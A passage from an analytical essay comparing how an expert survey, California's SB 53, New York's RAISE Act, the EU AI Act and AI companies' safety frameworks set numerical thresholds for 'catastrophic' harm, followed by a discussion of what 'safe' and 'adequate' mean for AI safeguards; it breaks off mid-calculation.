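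Under this rubric, the hospital attack is "substantial". Its 40 deaths fall within that level's range of 1 to 99, and the rubric's examples of substantial damage to infrastructure include hospitals that cannot function. Sixty more deaths would make the attack "severe", the same level as an attack that kills 900,000 people.

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 stayed above 5%. The next table gives the chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

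| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at hacking | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes developers careless | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

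Deaths are only one of ten ways to reach the top level, so these figures don't mean there is a one-in-five chance that AI weapons and cyberattacks will kill a million people by 2030. If they did, hardly any other political issue would matter as much.

### A million deaths or a hundred billion dollars

Saeri and colleagues accept that their anchors may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They suggest, for example, that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Other ratings in the rubric are also odd. It rates election interference as "minor", the same level as non-fatal injuries. It lists several countries without power as an example of a catastrophe but sets no minimum duration, so a one-day blackout in two small neighbouring states would seem to qualify.

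Deaths and money are easier to compare because the rubric gives numbers for both. "Substantial" begins at one death or $1 million, and "severe" at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both levels equate one death with $1 million. "Catastrophic" begins at about a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. At the lower levels' rate, the financial threshold would have been $1 trillion. Saeri and colleagues didn't intend the rubric to put a dollar value on lives, but an expert who took it literally would call a financial loss catastrophic at a tenth of the amount the lower levels imply.

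The financial levels also have a gap between them. "Severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The column for property damage has the same gap. It arose after six experts tested a draft in which "catastrophic" began at $10 billion. Because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, Saeri and colleagues raised that threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" where it was.

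They acknowledge the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, and explain that a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring without making it much more precise. That is reasonable, but they could have closed the gap without a sixth level by extending "severe" to $100 billion. One participant asked which category to choose for losses in that range.

How much this matters depends on how many losses fall in the gap. If financial losses followed the curve used above, about 68% of losses over $10 billion would fall there with *a* = 0.5, and 90% with *a* = 1. Experts who expected the same losses would then have given very different answers if some rounded losses in the gap up to "catastrophic" and others rounded them down to "severe".

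The physical harm column has no numerical gap, but "casualties" is ambiguous because it often includes the wounded. An accident that injures 500 people and kills none could be rated "minor" because nobody died or "severe" because it caused mass casualties.

Most readers will never see the rubric. The short version, on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* and in the paper's abstract, is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable. People probably remember the million deaths best.

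### What the experts had in mind

Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may have focused on different kinds of harm, or imagined different routes to the same level. The published written comments support this, and show that people made the choices the rubric left open in different ways.

The rubric doesn't specify whether the $100 billion in losses must come from a single event or can be a total across many. Comments on discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and fraud all use $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, presumably because that comes to $100 billion over five years. (The comments carry no identifiers, so a single expert may have written all four.) According to one of them, cyberattacks that use AI already cost far more than this. For someone who adds up losses this way, a catastrophe from cyberattacks is almost certain, while someone who looks for a single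 $100 billion attack might reasonably say 3%. The panel's figure of 21.0% may be an average of answers to both questions.

Experts weren't sure about the baseline either. One of them, commenting on AI systems that work less well for some groups of people, asked whether harm meant an absolute amount or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that misjudges certain patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. A more accurate blood test exists, but it is expensive and those patients might not have got it, so it is unclear whether their deaths should count as harm from the estimate.

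Another expert thought the question about inequality and unemployment was "severely flawed" because it ignored benefits. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion and the outcome "catastrophic", even in a future that went well for nearly everyone. The arithmetic is correct. An economist would want to subtract what the engineers' former employers saved and the value of what the engineers did next, but the rubric doesn't require this.

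On power centralisation, an expert worried that large companies could squeeze out new AI laboratories. The expert rated the resulting losses to investors and creditors "severe", the band for losses of $100 million to $10 billion. The amount fits, but few people would put the ruin of some start-up investors on the same level as a hundred deaths. The rubric allows this because it counts a dollar the same whoever loses it. It also treats reversibility unevenly, using it to separate levels of environmental damage but not levels of financial loss. One comment compared AI cyberattacks to earthquakes, in that they will keep happening at a catastrophic scale but a prepared society can rebuild after them.

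Some experts counted harm that had already happened. One said that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, so dangerous capabilities had already done "severe" harm. If so, the chance of at least severe harm by 2030 is 100%, however AI develops before then. An expert thinking about what future models might do would have answered a different question.

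The welfare of AI systems is the oddest case among the 24 risks. None of the ten columns covers harm to an AI system, so experts were told to adapt the column on human rights. Many found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues leave these ratings out of their main charts. Yet the statement that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe includes this one. It would have been easier to defend if it had covered only the other 23.

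### How firm is the 10% line?

Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and they note that small changes in the anchors could move some risks across it. Readers can use their published figures to estimate how small a change would be enough.

If harms again follow the curve with *a* = 0.5 and every anchor is multiplied by the same factor, false information, at 12.8%, drops below 10% once the anchors are 1.64 times as high, for example $164 billion instead of $100 billion. With *a* = 1, $128 billion is enough. Dangerous capabilities, the highest risk, would need anchors about 4.6 times as high with *a* = 0.5, or 2.15 times as high with *a* = 1. These changes are all modest compared with the tenfold one made after the draft was tested. If every expert had thought only of money, a financial anchor of $1 trillion would leave no risk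 above 10% on either curve. That assumption is extreme, since many comments discuss deaths or democracy, but it shows how much the headline result could depend on one cell of the rubric.

Even with the anchors fixed, sampling uncertainty gives false information an interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, which is too wide to place it firmly above the threshold.

The 10% is also a mean, which can differ from what any individual expert believes. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 95%, the average is 10.4%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and one of them put it at 40% for failures of governance. Their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, who may worry more than other experts do. Research on long-range forecasting has also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities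 than do superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

The risks in the study are far from independent, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, cautions against combining them into one figure. An engineered pandemic, for example, could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But if the study's categories overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than that of the most likely category, 21.5%. The study did not measure how much the categories overlap.

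In the same press release, Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, says that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at this level as intolerable. The paper makes a similar comparison with dam safety guidelines. The comparison is surely right for a million deaths, but it is much less convincing for $100 billion lost over five years. Cybercrime already costs more than $10 billion a year, so such a loss would be at most about double the present rate. Applying nuclear safety standards to these numbers requires knowing how much of the 10% is deaths, and the survey didn't ask experts to estimate deaths separately.

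The threshold also complicates comparisons with other forecasts. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters, made predictions about existential and catastrophic risks. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for forecasting tournaments of this kind, against their own panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. But the tournament's threshold was 800 million deaths, 800 times the panel's. On the curve with *a* = 0.5, this difference alone would bring 21.5% down to about 0.8%, and with *a* = 1 to about 0.03%. The groups may well disagree, since they contained different kinds of people, but we can't tell by how much from these two sets of numbers.

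### What the answers still show

The study still has value. The rubric's faults mainly affect the absolute probabilities, and have much less effect on comparisons in which the same experts used the same anchors twice.

The clearest of these comparisons is between the two scenarios. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks when experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. An expert who counts fraud as a yearly total presumably does so in both scenarios, so the choice of unit largely cancels out in the difference. The vagueness of "pragmatic" still affects the comparison, because each expert could have assumed a different set of policies.

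The experts also gave a whole distribution, which is more informative than the headline drawn from it. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the charts with an invented risk that has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. The exceedance probabilities are then 50% for at least substantial harm, 20% for at least severe harm and 5% for catastrophic harm. A reader who thinks the threshold for "catastrophic" is badly placed can use one of the others.

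The choice of threshold also changes how the risks rank. False information is fifth of the 24 by mean severity but lower by chance of catastrophe, because AI misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) move above it. A ministry that wants to prevent the worst outcomes could therefore draw different priorities from the same survey than one that wants to reduce harm in general.

Mean severity is also flawed because it treats the five levels as equal steps. A risk certain to cause severe harm and a risk equally likely to cause substantial or catastrophic harm both score 4, though the second might kill ten people or ten million. The top three risks all score 3.49 and the fifth scores 3.44, so their order means very little.

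In October the same team used a lower threshold. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the experts' answers with what 200 of the world's largest companies say publicly about AI risks, and plots the chance of "severe or catastrophic" harm. The chart's scale is marked from 20% to 60%, whereas no risk in the June paper had more than a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. Both papers draw on the same survey, so the experts had not become more pessimistic. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the chart uses medians and the June paper uses means. MIT's *Delphi findings* page lets visitors switch thresholds themselves, and shows "catastrophic" by default.

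Some of the experts' judgements about particular risks look fairly robust. Dangerous capabilities, along with weapons and cyberattacks, have the highest chances of catastrophe under business as usual and remain among the highest with mitigations. The effect of mitigations varies more between risks. They cut the chance by more than half for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, and by about two-fifths for power centralisation, from 18% to 11%. The chance fell further for competitive dynamics despite starting lower, although Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with higher starting values have more room to fall. The experts seem to have thought that slowing a race between AI developers would be easier than undoing a concentration of power. One suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, and police one another through it.

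## Numerical thresholds for catastrophe in AI laws, company policies and research

The threshold for "catastrophic" affects how a survey's results look, and in a law or a company's safety policy it can also determine which risks a developer has to assess, report or prevent. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have set thresholds for such words ranging from one death to millions, and some of their definitions contain no number.

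Two US states, California and New York, have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Gluck compares them in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many more kinds of AI system.

Five leading developers also define severe or catastrophic harm in their own policies: OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* and *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and xAI (2026) in the framework it put into effect in June. The oldest definition in the table comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

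| Source | Term | Threshold | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident" | Signed September 29, 2025; law |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Critical harm | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage | Passed June 12, 2025; since amended |
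| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Signed December 19, 2025; law |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | "significant impact on the Union market", through reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society | 2024; law |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Includes "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | 2024; law |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Severe harm | "death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | April 15, 2025; company policy |
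| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Systemic risk | Includes "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property losses, from one incident | May 28, 2026; company policy |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | Examples: "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026; company policy |
| Google | Severe harm | No number; worse than "significant" harm | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026; company policy |
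| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes | "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful impacts on humanity" | Version 2, April 7, 2026; company policy |
| xAI | Severe or systemic harm | No number; terms from the EU's code of practice | June 30, 2026; company policy |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not | 2008; academic definition |

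Bostrom and Ćirković left the range between their two examples open, so an event that kills a million people may or may not count as a global catastrophe. This matters little in a book, whose editors only need to decide roughly what it covers, but a law needs a more precise threshold so that companies can tell whether they have complied.

Under the EU's definitions, a single death can count as a serious incident, but systemic risk has no numerical threshold. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its template for companies, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), describes systemic risk more plainly as a risk of "large-scale harm" to health, safety, rights or society, but also doesn't specify how large the harm must be.

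### What SB 53 covers

A possible harm counts as a catastrophic risk in California only if it is large enough, comes from a single incident and happens in one of three ways. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

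The hospital attack killed forty patients, which is below the threshold, but serious injuries count the same as deaths, so another eleven badly injured patients would take the total past 50. Even then the attack probably wouldn't qualify, because the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. Criminals used an AI system to break in, and if they directed the work themselves, the model had that oversight. The same attack wouldn't qualify even with a thousand deaths, but one in which an AI system broke into the hospitals on its own and caused 51 deaths would.

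The law sets a threshold for the severity of a catastrophic risk but not for its probability. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance is material.

### From 100 deaths to 50

SB 53 did not always say 50. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a draft with a threshold of more than 100 people, and by the committee's hearing on September 11 the number had halved. Legislators rewrote most of the rest of the definition in the same two months:

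| Part of the definition | July draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Money | Over $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| What the harm must come from | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
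| Other crimes | Limited human intervention | No meaningful human oversight |
| Exclusions | None | Four, including public information and lawful federal activity |

The bill summary in the committee's September analysis gives no reason for the new number. It lists 13 changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The lower death threshold isn't among them, which is unsurprising because it widens the bill, while the listed changes narrow or soften it. One guess is that supporters won the lower number in exchange for the narrower wording elsewhere.

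The September draft may not cover more than the July one. On the curve from the previous section, halving the threshold raises the number of attacks that qualify by 41% if *a* is 0.5 and doubles it if *a* is 1. But the new wording also excludes some attacks regardless of size. A cyberattack that people carried out with a model's help and that killed 200 patients would have met the July definition but not the September one. A fraud against a million victims could have counted as a scheme in July but is hard to describe as a single incident. Which draft covers more depends largely on how often AI systems will do such things alone, which nobody knows yet.

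New York also lowered its threshold. The RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it used 100 and called the result "critical harm". Gluck compared that text with SB 53 in an earlier version of the same chart. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 uses California's definition. The term changed from "critical" to "catastrophic" even though the threshold fell, and most people would probably expect a catastrophe to be larger than a critical harm.

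### Exclusions

SB 53's exclusions involve value judgments as much as its numerical threshold does. According to the committee, legislators added at least three of these exclusions in response to opponents.

One exclusion covers information that a model gives out if people can find it in substantially similar form elsewhere. If a recipe for a poison is in every university library, keeping it out of a chatbot's answers may prevent few deaths, so the law counts only what the model adds. But a model can collect facts from forty papers and explain them to a beginner, and a court might have to decide whether the papers already offer that explanation in a "substantially similar form". The other source can't be a foundation model, the broad category of AI models that includes frontier models. Without that condition, once one company's model had released the recipe, the exclusion would cover every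 competitor's model that gave it out afterward.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If a federal agency lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed 200 people, the risk of those deaths would not be a catastrophic risk under the law. The reason may be that states have limited power to regulate the federal government. Because the exclusion applies however severe the harm is, readers of a company's report to California can't assume that a finding of "no catastrophic risk" rules out such deaths.

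The law also ignores losses in the value of shares. A cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of machinery passes the threshold, but one that only cuts the stock market's value by $500 billion does not. This exclusion is defensible because share prices often recover and a fall may reflect fear more than destruction, though pensioners who had to sell at the bottom would still have lost money. The rubric in the expert survey does not exclude such losses.

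The single-incident requirement also, in effect, excludes deaths spread across many small incidents. If conversations with a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year, the total would exceed the threshold of 50 deaths, but no single incident would.

Meta openly makes a similar choice. Its framework covers only outcomes whose effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta says that gradual or partly reversible harms are still serious and fall under its other safety processes. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently cause it at the same scale and cost without general-purpose AI. The framework therefore excludes attacks, regardless of how many people they would kill, if criminals can already carry them out at the same scale and cost without such AI.

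### The companies' own definitions

OpenAI's two frameworks set different thresholds for "severe harm". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI says it set this bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, risks of severe harm include a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths. The risk of an attack that kills 500 people is therefore a risk of severe harm under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but falls below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold.

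The difference is deliberate. OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework to show how its practices match new laws, and describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The governance framework notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping two definitions is reasonable, but using the term "catastrophic risk" for both makes it easy to quote the company misleadingly.

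Anthropic also keeps the legal definition separate, using "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and handling laws such as SB 53 in other documents. But the virologist and the economist from the earlier example would each understand the plain meaning differently. Anthropic's examples are more useful than the phrase "plain meaning", because a threat to human existence is clearly far above 50 deaths.

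Anthropic gives a more specific benchmark for one category, new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which count if they could cause events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Countries have reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, which is 140,000 times the number in SB 53, and estimates that include unreported deaths are much higher. Readers can easily picture this benchmark, but "consequences" could also include closed schools and lost income. It is therefore unclear whether a disease that killed one million people and shut down trade for five years would be comparable to COVID-19.

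In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google began to distinguish "significant" harm from "severe" harm and added a glossary that defines neither. Google ranks severe harm higher and attaches stronger requirements to it. But it sets its "critical capability levels" by working out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, so each level depends on a threshold for "severe" that outsiders can't see.

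Meta's list of specific outcomes is much less demanding than its general definition, which requires devastating effects on humanity and sounds like one of the strictest. One listed outcome is a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and the scenario for it includes the theft of a single company's most important intellectual property. That could ruin the company without devastating humanity. Either "significant" means much more here than it normally does, or Meta applies a lower threshold in practice than the one it states.

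xAI has changed its number the most. In August 2025 xAI (2025) focused on risks of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, which it called "catastrophic malicious use events". In December, xAI (2025) quoted SB 53's definition and said that its framework covered those risks and others. Its June 2026 framework describes its main risks without a figure for deaths or dollars. Someone who compares xAI's safety reports over that period can't assume that the company was looking for the same size of disaster throughout.

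Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on how well they define the risk they are willing to accept, and every company got less than 25%. Companies often used "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any condition, in numbers or in words, that an outsider could measure. The scoring was strict, with criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state both a severity and a probability, so their criticism also applies to numerical definitions such as "more than 50 deaths", which give only a severity.

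### Deaths and dollars

Many of these rules have the form "so many deaths or so many dollars". Dividing the dollars by the deaths gives the rate at which a rule treats the two as equal:

| Rule | Deaths | Dollars | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | 2,000, as a reading of "thousands" | $200 billion, as a reading of "hundreds of billions" | $100 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
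| SB 53 in July 2025, the first RAISE Act and xAI in August 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| The "catastrophic" level in the expert survey | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The highest rate is a thousand times the lowest. (Several of the rules count serious injuries along with deaths, so strictly their rates are per victim.)

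For comparison, governments have an official value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023 when it decided whether safety measures were worth their cost. The figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not from a price put on a particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $132 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to save, on average, one of them.

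California's rate is about one and a half times this value, and the first RAISE Act's is about three-quarters of it. The survey's rate is less than 1% of this value, and OpenAI's is more than seven times this value.

A rule that joins deaths and dollars with "or" contains two separate tests, and its drafters may have had separate reasons for each, or may just have liked round numbers. The thresholds therefore don't show that OpenAI values a life at a thousand times what the survey's designers do. SB 53 shows that such a rule doesn't work as an exchange rate. Suppose an incident kills 30 people, injures nobody else and destroys $600 million of property. If California treated a death as equal to $20 million, the total would be $1.2 billion and the incident would qualify. It doesn't, because 30 is below 50, $600 million is below $1 billion, and the law doesn't add the two together.

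The rates show that the rules are inconsistent in more than how strict they are. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a poisoning that kills 200,000 people and does little economic damage is severe, while a cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody falls short of "hundreds of billions". Under the survey's rubric, the cyberattack is catastrophic and the poisoning is only severe. If both rules used the same scale of severity, *s*(*x*), and differed only in the threshold *θ*, every event that passed the stricter rule would also pass the looser one. Each rule includes an event that the other excludes, so the scales themselves must differ.

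Real disasters usually combine deaths with economic damage, which hides some of this. A disease that killed 200,000 people would fall short of the survey's threshold of a million deaths, but it would probably cost well over $100 billion and so still count as catastrophic. Few events could kill a million people without first costing $100 billion, so the death threshold may seldom determine whether an event counts.

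Inflation also changes the rates. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion loses half its value in about 23 years, while the threshold of 50 deaths is unaffected. SB 53 provides for yearly recommendations on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, according to the committee, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Unless legislators raise the dollar threshold, losses that are smaller in real terms will count as catastrophic as prices rise.

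### Different numbers for different jobs

The size of a threshold makes sense only in relation to what happens when a risk or an event reaches it:

| Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|
| EU serious incident: one death | The provider may have to report it to the authorities |
| SB 53 critical safety incident: for example, any death or injury from loss of control of a frontier model | The developer must report it within 15 days |
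| SB 53 catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks |
| First RAISE Act: 100 deaths or serious injuries | A developer may not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of this |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*: thousands of deaths or grave injuries | The company tracks the relevant capabilities and prepares safeguards |
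| Expert survey: more than a million deaths | An expert assigns points to the top level |
| Bostrom and Ćirković: 10 million deaths | The event counts as a global catastrophe in an academic book |

A simple calculation shows why a ban might need a higher threshold than a report. Suppose a risk has probability *p*, a measure removes a share *r* of that probability, and the measure costs *C*. Counting only these factors, it is worth taking if the harm *H* satisfies:

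*H* > *C* / (*p* × *r*)

Let *p* be 1% and *r* be one half. If a safety report costs $1 million, it is worth the money when the harm would exceed $200 million, or about 15 deaths at the Department of Transportation's value for a life. If stopping a release costs $1 billion, the harm has to exceed $200 billion, or about 15,000 deaths. Someone who values lives the same way in both cases should therefore set the threshold a thousand times higher for stopping a release than for a safety report.

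New York's changes fit this pattern. When the threshold fell from 100 to 50, the law also lost its ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and came to rely on disclosure, as California's does. Meta used to place a model in its upper risk levels only if the model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now a substantial contribution is enough. In the same revision, Meta replaced "Stop" at the critical level with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the high level with "Deploy with mitigations". In both cases a lower bar came with a milder consequence, although Meta didn't connect the two in its change log.

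The calculation does not explain the largest numbers in the table. No company has to stop anything when an expert scores a risk at 20 points or when two editors exclude an event from their book, so by the same calculation those thresholds could be very low. The researchers set them high because they wanted to study extreme events. That is a good reason, but it makes a threshold of a million deaths a poor guide to when a regulator should act.

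The calculation also doesn't explain why the rate between deaths and dollars differs from rule to rule. If a ban costs a thousand times as much as a report, the death and dollar thresholds should both rise a thousandfold, which leaves the rate unchanged. There could still be other reasons for an unusual rate. For example, a state that made developers pay compensation might set its dollar threshold high because a company can repay lost money but can't undo deaths.

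## What "safe", "adequate" and "insufficient" compare with

The thresholds for "catastrophic" concern how large a harm is. "Safe", "adequate" and "insufficient" concern the risk that remains once people have taken precautions. Someone who calls a system safe claims that its remaining risk meets a standard:

*R* ≤ *T*

Safeguards are "adequate" if the risk they leave is no higher than the standard allows, and "insufficient" if it is higher. More testing can improve an estimate of the remaining risk, but people have to choose how much risk the standard allows.

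### Safe as acceptable

The best-known account of that choice is William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which came from a study under the auspices of the US National Academy of Sciences. Lowrance held that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. Scientists first estimate how often a product will hurt people and how badly, and then somebody judges whether that is acceptable. In *Public safety*, a *Physics Today* editorial about the book, Davis (1976) concluded that scientists and engineers cannot evaluate safety, because the second step belongs to the public or its representatives. On this view, an engineer who calls a nuclear plant safe is making more than an engineering judgment.

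Similar definitions are still in use. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines safety as a state in which aviation risks are "controlled to an acceptable level", a definition quoted by the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk".

An action can be unsafe even when its risk is acceptable, because acceptability depends on what people stand to gain. A dying patient can reasonably accept an operation that kills one patient in five, but nobody would call the operation safe. Fleeing slavery in the American South was also plainly unsafe, but the risk was acceptable to the people who fled.

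Fischhoff (1994) argued in *Acceptable Risk* that people judging a technology's risk should also consider its benefits and the views of everyone exposed to the risk. This is sensible advice for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but "safe" is a confusing word for the result. If "safe" just means "acceptable", an AI model with a given chance of helping a poisoner would be safe if it also cured diseases and unsafe if its only other use was writing jokes. It would be clearer to say that both models are equally dangerous and that the benefits of one may justify the danger.

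Lowrance's division of labour still holds despite this objection. Even if benefits play no part in the meaning of "safe", somebody has to judge how low a risk must be to count as safe.

### Absolute safety, relative safety and uncertainty

*Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (Möller, Hansson and Peterson, 2006) distinguishes the absolute sense of "safe" (no risk of the harm) from the relative sense (a risk below some level). The US Supreme Court adopted the relative sense in a 1980 case about workplace benzene. It held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and noted that few people consider driving a car unsafe.

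Max Boholm, Möller and Hansson later studied everyday language. According to their abstract, people often use "safe" in comparative form ("safer"), which counts against an all-or-nothing reading. This evidence is only suggestive, because people also say "flatter", even though "flat" is an absolute adjective.

Möller, Hansson and Peterson also argue that safety depends on both how much harm people expect and how well they know the risk. Suppose testers try to get dangerous instructions out of two AI models. Model A gives none in 300 attempts. Model B gives them 200 times in a million attempts, or once in 5,000. Although A has the better record, most people would feel safer with B, because after only 300 attempts A's true failure rate could be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is fifty times B's rate.

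Probability already covers this for these two models. A statistician who started with no opinion about model A would estimate its failure rate at about 1 in 300 rather than zero, so A has the higher risk. This approach works less well when nobody can give a meaningful probability, as with a trick that no tester has thought of.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, argues that engineers face such cases all the time, because they can't foresee every new kind of failure or how people will react to a new design. Some drivers, for example, brake later once they have better brakes. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making*, likewise concludes that safety requires less uncertainty as well as less risk. Whichever side is right, a report that calls a model safe should also state how much testing supports that verdict.

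### Two entries in one glossary

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets different standards in its entries for "safety" and "safety case". Bengio and colleagues define safety as an AI system being "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system ...", and a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe in a given operational context".

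A system can meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose a company sells an AI system that designs proteins for drug researchers. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody uses it to start an epidemic that kills a million people, and otherwise it does no harm. The system is safe by the first standard because it is unlikely to cause harm. But the expected number of deaths is 1,000 a year, and a health ministry that allowed only ten expected deaths a year would reject the safety case.

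An AI system can also be acceptable without clearly being safe by Bengio and colleagues' definition. One that ranks emergency patients by urgency might see 200,000 patients a year and make a harmful mistake with one in 10,000. It would then harm about 20 people a year, so it is almost certain to cause harm. If nurses working without it would harm 60, the ministry may well find it acceptable. The system is unlikely to harm any particular patient, so it would be safe by the definition if harm were measured per patient instead of per year, but the definition doesn't specify which to use.

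The first definition mentions only probability, but the word "acceptably" makes severity relevant, because deciding how unlikely a harm should be requires considering how bad it would be.

The safety case also needs evidence. An untested system may be safe, but its developer can't yet show that it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", and it too makes the verdict specific to a given context.

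Both entries may also cover less than readers expect. The definition of safety mentions misuse and malfunctions, but the Safety Report has a third category, systemic risks, which includes effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. Under a strict reading of the definition, a chatbot that worked as intended would be safe even if its users gradually lost the ability to think for themselves.

### Adequate for what?

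Bengio and colleagues define a safeguard as a protective measure "intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". A filter that never works is therefore still a safeguard, and a writer who means that a safeguard works has to add a word like "adequate".

Hansson says that designers must first answer the question "safe against what?" People normally hold a bridge's engineers responsible if it collapses, but not if someone dives off it or throws things at passing ships. For AI safeguards, "adequate" leaves at least four questions open:

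| Question | An easy standard | A hard standard |
|---|---|---|
| Against which attacker? | A teenager who asks once | A state laboratory with months to spare |
| For which harm? | Insulting messages | A biological weapon |
| At what failure rate? | 1 in 20 | 1 in a million |
| Compared with what? | The same model without safeguards | Not releasing the model |

Almost any safeguard is adequate by the easy standards, and perhaps none is by the hard ones.

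Even a precise failure rate settles little by itself. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests. The expected harm in a year is:

*E* = *N* × *f* × *D*

*N* is the number of harmful requests, *f* is the share that get through (here 1%), and *D* is the average damage from each one that does. With invented but not absurd numbers, the same safeguard gives these results:

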